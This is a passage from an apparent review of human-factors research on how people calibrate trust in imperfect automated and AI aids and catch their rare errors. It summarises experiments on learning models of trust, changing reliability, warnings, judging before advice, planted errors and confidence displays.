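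*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of AI that recognises pills, lists three properties of trust from earlier research. Trust at one moment is close to trust just before it, errors lower trust more than successes raise it, and trust stabilises with experience. Both models have the first two properties. When the estimate is 75%, an error is three times as far from it as a success, so the error moves the estimate three times as much. Yang and colleagues found about the same ratio in trust ratings, so their result can be explained without assuming that people are especially sensitive to bad news. But the models also imply a higher ratio for more reliable aids, and in their experiment reliability had no significant effect on the size of the changes in trust.

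Only the count model implies that people react less to each error as they gain experience.

### Tracking a system that changes

*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) studied how well people track reliability when it changes without warning. Participants classified ships into six types using a set of rules. They rated their confidence, saw an automated recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and used a slider to estimate the probability that the automation's next recommendation would be correct.

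The paper reports two experiments, and the same researchers published a third in 2022 that used the same task. The three experiments involved 260 students at the University of Western Australia.

| Experiment | Recommendations | Reliability of the automation |
|---|---|---|
| One change | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40, then 75% |
| Repeated switches | 160 | Alternating between 95% and 55% every 40, starting with either, or 75% throughout |
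| Temporary drop | 160 | 90% for 40, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

On average, people's estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest recommendation strongly affected the next estimate (a recency effect). The automation's record did not justify this effect, because each block of recommendations contained a fixed number of errors, so one error made another slightly less likely.

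This is the opposite of the immediate reaction that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev found in repeated choices. Both results could be right, since one concerns choices and the other stated probabilities, but an experimenter should not assume that ratings will follow the same pattern as choices.

A period of low reliability also reduced people's estimates of the automation's reliability after it had become reliable again. Slow learning could produce this effect by itself. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 84% and learns at a rate of 0.04, and the automation's reliability drops from 90% to 30%. By the end of the period of low reliability, her estimate will be about 42%. Once reliability returns to 90%, her estimate will rise to 69% after 20 recommendations, 81% after 40 and 88% after 80.

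Hutchinson and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept automation's advice when they thought it was more reliable than they were. But after a period of low reliability, acceptance and perceived reliability diverged, so a model that accurately predicts how reliable people think the automation is might not predict how often they follow its advice.

### A fast learner and a slow learner

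Strickland et al. (2024) used the data from all three experiments to compare eight models of learning. They left out 20 participants who did not seem to engage with the question about reliability, and fitted each model separately to each of the other 240. They then scored the models on how closely they fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

The best model overall combined two delta rules with different learning rates. In this model, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally reports the slow one. If the gap between them exceeds a threshold, the person takes this as a sign that the system has changed and reports the fast one. This model scored best in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, one participant's unusual answers made a different model score best.

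In the group that began with 90% reliability and dropped to 75%, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 31 percentage points. Someone with these values who started with both estimates at 90% would respond as follows.

| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 87% | 59% | 87% |
| A second error in a row | 85% | 38% | 38% |
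| A correct recommendation | 85% | 60% | 85% |

One error hardly affects a user's confidence in the system, but two in a row make her think it has broken down. If an expense system misreads every receipt from one hotel, a clerk who processes three of those receipts in a row may therefore lose far more confidence than one who sees the same three errors days apart.

This example uses averages, and small differences in the values can change the result. With the averages from the group whose automation stayed at 75%, a single error would lower the reported estimate from 90% to 50%. Large reactions to short runs fit a finding by Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*. They had 20 people watch a simulated robot sort objects, and people judged its reliability before they had seen enough to be confident in their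 judgements.

The count model did poorly because it gives old and new outcomes the same weight, so it cannot produce a recency effect. In most of the groups, the automation's reliability changed, so giving more weight to recent outcomes was sensible. But the model with two learners also clearly beat the count model in the group whose automation was 75% reliable throughout. People in that group seem to have allowed for changes in reliability that did not happen.

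The average result does not show the large differences between participants. For 83% of them, one model was clearly better than the others, but the best model was not the same for everyone.

| How the person's estimate changes | Share of these participants, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|
| Fast and slow delta rules | 17–48% |
| One delta rule | 5–22% |
| In occasional steps, when the current estimate seems wrong | 4–37% |
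| By recalling single experiences or an overall average | 0–43% |
| Not at all | 4–47% |
| By counting | 0–9% |

Each group had only about 25 people with a clear best model, so the percentages are rough. The 47% whose estimates did not change came from the group in which reliability fell from 90% to 70% and then recovered. Some of them may not have noticed any change, and others may not have been trying. An employer could not count on every clerk to update their beliefs after a similar decline, even if the clerks learned the right answer every time. Tan and colleagues asked people to watch for a decline, which is a different task.

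Participants in the experiments also saw many more errors than the clerk would with a very reliable system. At 90% reliability, one recommendation in ten was wrong on average, and nobody has shown that the same learning rates apply when only one in 100 is wrong.

### Why people underestimate a reliable system

People using highly reliable automation tended to underestimate its reliability at first. In the model with two learners, the average starting estimate was 74% for automation that was 95% reliable. In the temporary drop experiment, the researchers told participants that the automation had been right 90% of the time, but the three groups' average starting estimates were 77%, 80% and 84%.

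People who start with a low estimate of a system's reliability and learn slowly can underestimate it for a long time. Someone who starts at 78% and learns at a rate of 0.03 will reach only 86% after 40 recommendations from a system that is 90% reliable.

The slider may have made people seem more pessimistic than they were. It returned to 50% before each answer, and Strickland et al. note that this could have pulled answers towards the middle. The scale's upper limit of 100% can also lower the average answer. If a person believes that reliability is 90% but her answers vary with a standard deviation of about 14 points, as in several of the groups, they will average about 84%. The fitted starting estimates already allow for this limit, so it doesn't explain why those estimates were low.

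People whose automation started at 55% instead overestimated it on average, with a mean starting estimate of 67%. Participants may have begun with a moderate expectation, which was too low for good automation and too high for bad.

Researchers' descriptions of a system can affect people's expectations of it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, researchers described an aid with 65% reliability as "only reasonably reliable" and one with 90% reliability as "highly reliable". If two groups given these descriptions differ in trust, the experimenter can't tell how much of the difference comes from the description and how much from the aid's record.

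### What missed errors do to the estimate

The clerk rarely learns for certain whether a recommendation was right. If she misses an error, she counts it as a success. Both learning models then receive the wrong input, and further experience doesn't correct it.

Let p be the error rate, h the share of errors she catches, and f the share of correct recommendations she wrongly considers faulty. The error rate she perceives is

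p × h + (1 − p) × f

The following figures are illustrative, not experimental, and describe the ideal observer from the discussion of rare targets, who has a sensitivity of 2 and considers misses and false alarms equally bad. At an error rate of 10%, she catches 46% of errors and doubts 1.8% of correct recommendations. She perceives an error rate of 0.1 × 0.46 + 0.9 × 0.018 = 6.2%, so the system seems about 94% reliable to her.

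Her false alarms partly offset her misses. If she considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, she catches 85% of errors but also doubts 17% of correct recommendations, so the system seems only 76% reliable to her.

| True reliability | Apparent reliability, equal costs | Apparent reliability, a miss costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 76% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 98% |

The last column assumes that she counts every recommendation she flags as an error. But she may flag one to be safe while thinking the system is probably right. If so, the system will seem more reliable to her than these figures indicate.

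Missed errors can also lead to more missed errors. In the example with equal costs, the clerk set her criterion as if she knew that the error rate was 10%. If she instead comes to believe that it is the 6.2% she perceives, she will demand stronger evidence before flagging a recommendation and will catch only 36% of errors. The system will then seem 96% reliable, so she will demand even stronger evidence. If she keeps adjusting, she will end up catching about 11% of errors and believing that the system is about 99% reliable, although it is still wrong one time in ten. Unlike in the loop that Lee and See described, her estimate of the system's reliability rises even though she examines every recommendation as closely as before.

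The ship experiments, where people underestimated reliable automation, may not contradict this prediction, because those participants learned the right answer every time and so could not count a missed error as a success. A clerk without feedback might underestimate the system's reliability at first and overestimate it later. For a while, the two mistakes could cancel out and make her look well calibrated.

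Missing feedback can also make a system look worse than it is. In some tasks, people judge the system by whether it agrees with their own answers. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. A perfect system will agree with her only 70% of the time. If she trusts her own answers completely, she will blame the system for her own mistakes and think it is 70% reliable. A system that is right half the time will agree with her on half of the questions.

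Whether a user overestimates or underestimates the system's reliability therefore depends on how she judges it. A clerk who approves everything that looks fine will probably overestimate it, because he counts the errors he doesn't notice as correct answers. A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the AI's opinion may underestimate it, because she counts every disagreement against the AI.

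Estimates of a system's reliability can be poorly calibrated but still sensitive, meaning that they rise when the reliability rises. The clerk in the example with equal costs can tell a 90% system from a 99% one, although she overestimates both. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) evaluated both calibration and sensitivity while varying how much people used a decision aid and how noticeable its errors were. If missed errors distort people's estimates, hard-to-see errors should make an aid seem more reliable than obvious errors do, and longer use should not remove the difference.

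### Systems that improve or get worse

In the Dalhousie University experiment mentioned earlier, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares (*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, 2024). The split was always 51 to 49, and each picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. An automated aid recommended an answer before each picture. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust in the aid after every ten pictures but never learned the right answers.

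Both groups saw an aid that was right 75% of the time overall, but one group's aid improved over time and the other's declined. If people averaged over all the recommendations, both groups would end with an estimate of about 75%. If they instead used a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03 and a starting estimate of 75%, they would end at about 97% for the improving aid and about 53% for the declining one.

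Neither prediction fits the results. When the aid got worse, trust stayed high at first and then fell. When the aid improved from a 50% error rate, trust also fell and did not recover even in the last block, when the aid made no errors. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people may have disregarded the aid after its poor start or not noticed that it improved.

The task made the aid's improvement hard to see. If people were right 70% of the time alone and judged the aid by how often it agreed with their own impression, its apparent reliability would rise only from 50% to 70% while its true reliability rose from 50% to 100%. But even that smaller rise should have increased trust somewhat, so the task's difficulty can't fully explain why trust fell.

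In a second experiment, the aid's reliability started at 70%, improved to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that an aid should be about 70% reliable before people start using it, though they add that the figure may depend on the application.

The evidence for that threshold is weak. The researchers recruited the 49 people in the second experiment separately and compared them with the earlier group, so the two groups may have differed in more than the aid's starting reliability. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the earlier group had trusted the 50% aid. That is hard to explain if people could tell early on that an aid was reliable. It suggests that the two groups had different expectations or that nobody could yet judge the aid well.

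In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants did a similar task, again without feedback, but answered once before seeing the recommendation and gave a final answer after seeing it. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), participants learned the right answer after every picture. Each analysis included 80 people recruited online.

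| Experiment | Feedback | Trust in the improving aid | Trust in the declining aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | None | Fell | Stayed high, then fell |
| Holland and colleagues | None | No significant change | No significant change, similar level |
| Holland and Neyedli | After every picture | No significant change | No significant change, higher level |

Even with feedback, trust did not follow reliability. People whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even at the end, when the first group's aid was right only half the time and the other group's was perfect. First impressions seem to have lasted through 300 recommendations.

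In the ship experiments, by contrast, people's estimates did change with reliability, although they also received feedback. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers asked and when. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the next recommendation would be right, on the same screen that showed whether the last one was right. The Dalhousie researchers asked once every ten pictures whether people agreed that they could trust the system. A person may update a probability after an error without changing her general attitude. Experimenters who want to know whether people have learned the error rate should therefore ask about it directly, as well as about trust.

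The Dalhousie series does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the experiments used different groups of people and in only one did participants give an answer before seeing the recommendation. To measure the effect, researchers would show everyone the same recommendations and randomly choose who learns the right answers. They would also record which errors people notice, because feedback teaches people what errors look like and may help them catch later ones.

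People's behaviour followed reliability better than their trust did. Holland and colleagues measured how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Switching tended to increase as the aid improved and decrease as it got worse. The difference between the two trends was significant, although neither trend was significant alone. The sample was also selective, since the researchers excluded 59 of the original 139 participants, mainly because their first answers were barely better than guessing.

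People could have switched more often without learning anything about the aid. When the aid is right half the time, a person who is right 70% of the time is right in 70% of her disagreements with it. When the aid is perfect, she is wrong in all of them. If people feel less sure when they are wrong, they will switch more often with a better aid, even if they don't notice that it is better. A researcher could test this by comparing how often people switch with better and worse aids when they are equally confident in their first answers.

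*The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions* reports that early experiences with AI advice can anchor people's behaviour, causing them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time, and that trust and reliance change differently over time. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system. The count model implies the same, because each new error has less effect on a long record. This tolerance is reasonable if the system's reliability is stable, but it could delay the clerk's response if an update made the expense system less reliable.

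## Ways to help people catch rare errors

An employer who wants clerks to catch more errors can warn them about the system, have them decide before they see its advice, plant extra errors for them to find, or have the system show a confidence rating. Some of these remedies may improve a clerk's sensitivity, and others may only lower her criterion. She catches more errors either way, but a lower criterion also leads her to make more needless queries, which can easily outnumber the extra errors she catches when errors are rare.

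Most tests of these remedies used aids that often erred. In the experiments on warnings, on asking people to judge first, and on the wording of alerts, the aid was wrong in at least one in six cases. Experiments with rarer targets mostly had people search images without AI advice.

### Warnings and stated error rates

A warning takes seconds to read. It could lead the clerk to open more receipts, or to accept weaker evidence that a recommendation is wrong.

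*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with a total of 616 people. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, an AI recommendation appeared above the picture. The AI was wrong on ten samples, all with the same close 60-to-40 split. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

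| Experiment | Message beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | The same, but "80%" and "correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
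| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The group that saw the "wrong" message did make fewer errors on average, but the difference was not significant, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 18 percentage points fewer errors to 5 points more. The only groups that differed significantly were those given the "20% wrong" message and no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

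The general warning seemed to work well in the second experiment and hardly at all in the third, but chance could explain the difference. Combining the two experiments gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a rough interval from 1 to 16. Even so, warned participants in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI. The warned participants could see all the evidence they needed, and people working alone nearly always read that evidence correctly.

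People can know that a system makes errors without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong. In the first experiment, people who received no accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed its wrong advice most often.

The messages had no visible downside. In the first experiment, the three groups made similar numbers of errors on samples where the AI was right. But nobody in these experiments read that an AI was wrong 1% of the time, and such a message might have made them check less.

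Stronger wording may have more effect. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) trained people without medical experience to look for cancers in mammograms, on which red boxes marked suspicious areas. Telling participants that incorrect boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer had no detectable effect, compared with telling them that the boxes helped. In a second experiment, half of the 40 participants were told to use the boxes, and the other half read "Please IGNORE the CAD [computer-aided detection] cues and DO NOT use them".

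When the red boxes were wrong, people told to ignore them missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than people encouraged to rely on them. They still benefited from correct boxes, probably because a red box is hard to ignore. Half the images in that task contained a cancer. When only 10% did, the instruction reduced false alarms but not misses. Kunar and Watson had no group with a neutral instruction, so some of the difference may come from the encouragement given to the other group. An employer also can't sensibly buy a system and tell clerks to ignore it.

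### Judging before seeing the advice

If a clerk decides on a claim before she sees the AI's recommendation, the recommendation can't influence what she looks at first. If her decision differs from the recommendation, she knows to look at the claim again.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared two procedures in a similar mammogram task. Twenty people read 1,000 images under each, and 10% of the images contained a cancer. In one, the red boxes appeared with the image. In the other, people answered first, then saw the boxes and answered again. The boxes correctly marked 60% of the cancers but also appeared on a quarter of the healthy images, so the aid made an error on about 27% of all images.

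| | Boxes shown at once | Boxes shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed overall | 29% | 21% |
| Cancers missed when the box was right | 6% | 11% |

False alarms did not differ significantly. In this task, the second answer added only about half a second to the 1.3 seconds the first took.

The gain came mostly from images where the box marked the wrong place, and some of it may come from how answers were scored. People only had to say whether a cancer was present. Kunar suggests that when a box appeared after they had answered "no", they assumed it marked something they had overlooked. If they changed their answer to "yes" because of a box in the wrong place, they received credit for a cancer they had not seen.

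Judging first could also increase misses if the aid were more accurate. It raised the miss rate by 5 points when the box was right, perhaps because people stuck to their first answer. It lowered the miss rate for the other cancers by 15 to 28 points, depending on how the overall averages weight the different kinds of image. If those effects stayed the same, judging first would increase total misses once the aid correctly marked more than about 74–85% of cancers. Nobody has tested whether they would, but judging first can't be assumed to help with an aid that is right 98% of the time.

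Making the second look optional worked poorly. In another experiment, people could choose to see the boxes after their first answer, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared at once, though they also raised fewer false alarms.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that people may abandon a good first judgement after seeing bad advice. They had 150 people read witness statements in three invented criminal cases and rate the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which contradicted the statements in the third case.

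Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But the people who judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them were right then, not significantly more than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's rating first. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. About 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

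In the first experiment, only 17% of people accepted the wrong rating, so many of the others must have chosen "medium", which counted as wrong. They may have noticed the conflict and compromised. Agudo and colleagues suggest giving disagreements to another person instead of asking the first one to reconsider. This would preserve the first judgement but add work, and when the AI rarely errs, most disagreements will come from the first person's mistakes.

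The larger drawback is that people who judge first must do the task themselves. A clerk who has to decide on all 20 claims herself must open every receipt, which takes ten minutes that the system would otherwise save her. The method suits tasks where a first judgement is quick, or where the system exists only to give a second opinion. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people decide alone first, so the results may not reflect how people use a tool that displays its advice immediately.

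### Planted errors and practice

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so an employer could plant errors to make them seem more common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the clerk is the ideal observer from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 2 and equal costs for misses and false alarms. She catches about three of the 20 errors and wrongly flags one or two correct recommendations. If her employer adds 225 planted errors, a fifth of the recommendations she sees are wrong. If she adjusts her criterion to that rate, she catches about 12 of the 20 real errors but wrongly flags 44 correct recommendations.

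For each additional real error she catches, she therefore makes nearly five more needless queries, and she also spends time on the planted errors. She would behave the same way if she believed a miss was about 12 times as bad as a needless query, so planting errors is useful mainly when an employer can't get people to take misses seriously enough by other means.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two screening methods in a laboratory simulation of cancer screening. The benchmark was double screening, the method used in the Australian state of Victoria, in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image, and the time saved was used to add images that always contained a target. These catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People knew about the catch trials and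 received feedback on them.

Catch trials seem to have increased both hits and false alarms compared with double screening. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence of better sensitivity in either of two experiments, and they advised against a clinical trial. Each procedure had only 13 or 14 initial readers, so a modest improvement remains possible. Catch trials also slowed readers down. In the first experiment, readers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. By a rough calculation, one reader with catch trials needed about 46 minutes per 100 real images, while two readers without catch trials needed a combined 44 minutes.

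Short bursts of practice need fewer planted targets. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 practice images, half of which contained a target, and gave people feedback during these blocks. People then missed the rare targets no more often than the targets in the practice blocks. False alarms rose, and sensitivity stayed about the same. Later studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer found better sensitivity after such bursts. But the effect wears off within a few dozen images, so practice has to be frequent. The 400 practice images in the luggage experiment added 40% to the workload.

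Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In the same line of research, people missed fewer rare tools when another tool appeared often, but putting a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting misread amounts may therefore help the clerk catch errors like the one on claim 7, but not wrong tax advice.

The employer has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them and tell clerks about them. A clerk who attributes them to the system will think it much less reliable than it is, and may start to reject its good advice.

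Another option is to let people experience failures during training. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process control system. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more completely, though still not completely enough. This fits the finding by Reichenbach and colleagues that an early failure made people less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Training failures have little downside because they happen once and harm nobody, but more checking doesn't guarantee that people will notice more errors.

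### Feedback and probability ratings

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* combines several remedies in one field experiment. Participants decided whether a picture of a white blood cell showed a blast cell, a sign of cancer. They had no AI advice, so the results apply only indirectly to checking AI.

The researchers first reanalysed data from 96 students who had been told how common blast cells were. When 10% of the pictures showed one, the students missed 51% of them. Taking the majority vote of seven students made the miss rate higher still. If each person is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three people is right with probability

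p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three people review independently and each has less than a 50% chance of recognising a rare error, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than one person working alone. For example, if each person has a 40% chance, the majority has only a 35% chance.

The field experiment involved 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the pictures that needed labels. One picture in three was a test item with a known answer, and people received feedback only on those. The researchers randomly varied whether 20% or 50% of the test items showed blast cells, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

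When blast cells made up 20% of both the test items and the pictures that needed labels, individuals missed 35–40% of the blast cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other pictures. When half the test items were blast cells, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the pictures that needed labels were the same. Raising the overall share of blast cells from 20% to 30%, with feedback on the extra ones, was enough to shift people's answers.

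Probability ratings helped when the researchers combined nine people's answers. In the group with 20% blast cells among the test items, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of them. Averaged probabilities missed fewer, because a doubtful "40%" carries information that a "no" discards. The researchers then corrected the ratings with

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the original rating and f the corrected one. They chose α and β to fit the test items, whose answers they knew. A positive β raises every rating, and α stretches or compresses the differences between them.

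The researchers first corrected each person's ratings separately, which raised the individual miss rate to nearly 60%. The averages of these corrected ratings were too low. In one example, roughly three quarters of the pictures with an average between about 29% and 43% showed a blast cell. The researchers then corrected the averages in the same way, and the combined ratings missed about 9% of blast cells, with false alarms on about 3% of other pictures. The researchers did not test the simpler procedure of averaging the original ratings and correcting only the averages.

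Training an AI system on people's labels can also pass on their misses. A model trained on the yes-or-no labels from the group for whom blast cells were rare missed 24% of the blast cells.

To apply this to AI advice, an employer could ask several clerks how likely each recommendation is to be wrong, then use claims that an auditor has already settled to correct their average estimates. Nine opinions per claim would be far too expensive for routine expenses, but perhaps not for medical or legal decisions. The correction also requires known errors. The field experiment had 116 different test pictures of blast cells, and at an error rate of 2%, an auditor would have to review about 5,800 recommendations to find that many errors.

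### Showing how sure the system is

If a system's errors are concentrated in its low-confidence recommendations, showing its confidence tells people which recommendations to check. A graded alarm shows confidence by using several levels, such as "possible" and "probable", instead of one.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the system marks 100 as uncertain, including 12 of the wrong ones. The clerk can open the receipts for those 100 in 50 minutes, while opening all 1,000 would take more than eight hours. If she opens no receipts and judges only from the screen, with a sensitivity of 2 and misses and false alarms equally bad, she should catch about seven errors with the marks instead of three without them, with hardly any more false alarms.

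The benefit of showing an AI's confidence depends on how well that confidence tracks correctness. Marking a wrong recommendation as confident can make people less likely to catch the error than if it had no mark. The benefit also shrinks as the system improves. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and those marked uncertain are six times as likely as average to be wrong, then only 0.6% of the uncertain recommendations will be wrong, and people may learn to ignore the mark.

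Hedged wording does not replace grading. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 people each search 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. In four experiments, an aid that was right 67% of the time showed a message beside the image.

| Message when the aid suspected cancer | Message otherwise |
|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None |
| "Cancer Likely" | None |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
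| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed the fewest cancers with the first version, and false alarms did not differ detectably between versions. The word "likely" applied equally to every alert, so it could not help people tell correct alerts from false ones. It was also untrue, because only 20 of the aid's 110 alerts (18%) were on images with a cancer.

An explicit all-clear also seems to do harm. People depended more on the aid when it gave a result for every image than when it flagged only suspected cancers. The expense system might therefore work better if it flagged only the claims to hold and didn't print "pay" on the rest. Patterson and Kunar compared separate experiments, so differences between the groups of participants may partly explain these results.

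### Choosing a remedy

Which remedy makes sense depends on whether the person could recognise the error, and what she would have to do first.

| Kind of error | Example | Most promising remedies | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible on the screen | Dinner for four, next to a receipt for two | A quick judgement before the advice appears, planted errors with feedback, failures in training | More needless queries |
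| Visible only after checking | A wrong amount, with the receipt one click away | Showing the evidence beside the advice, sending people to uncertain or expensive cases | Time, and looking without seeing |
| Not recognisable by this person | Wrong advice about hotel tax, for a clerk who doesn't know the rule | A specialist, an independent source, an automatic test, or not using the system for this task | The price of outside knowledge |

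A warning is a weak remedy for errors that people can see only by checking, because a clerk reviewing expense claims must still decide which of many receipts to open. Showing each receipt on the same screen as the claim removes that decision. When this is impractical, the clerk can use the amount at stake to choose what to check, even without a confidence mark, because checking a $2,000 claim can prevent more harm than checking a taxi fare.

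Paying more attention can't help the clerk catch errors she is unable to recognise. Her sensitivity to them is zero, so faulty and correct tax advice look equally suspicious to her however long she reads. If a warning makes her flag 30% of all tax advice, she will catch 30% of the errors and object to 30% of the correct advice. With 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, she would catch six errors and needlessly query 294 correct recommendations. Adding a second clerk with the same training wouldn't help. If she judges each case before seeing the advice, she will only have a guess to compare it with.

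An employer can find out which errors fall into this group by planting examples of each kind and giving clerks unlimited time, all the documents and a reason to look hard. If clerks still flag one kind of error no more often than they flag correct recommendations, their approval in daily work won't protect against that kind.
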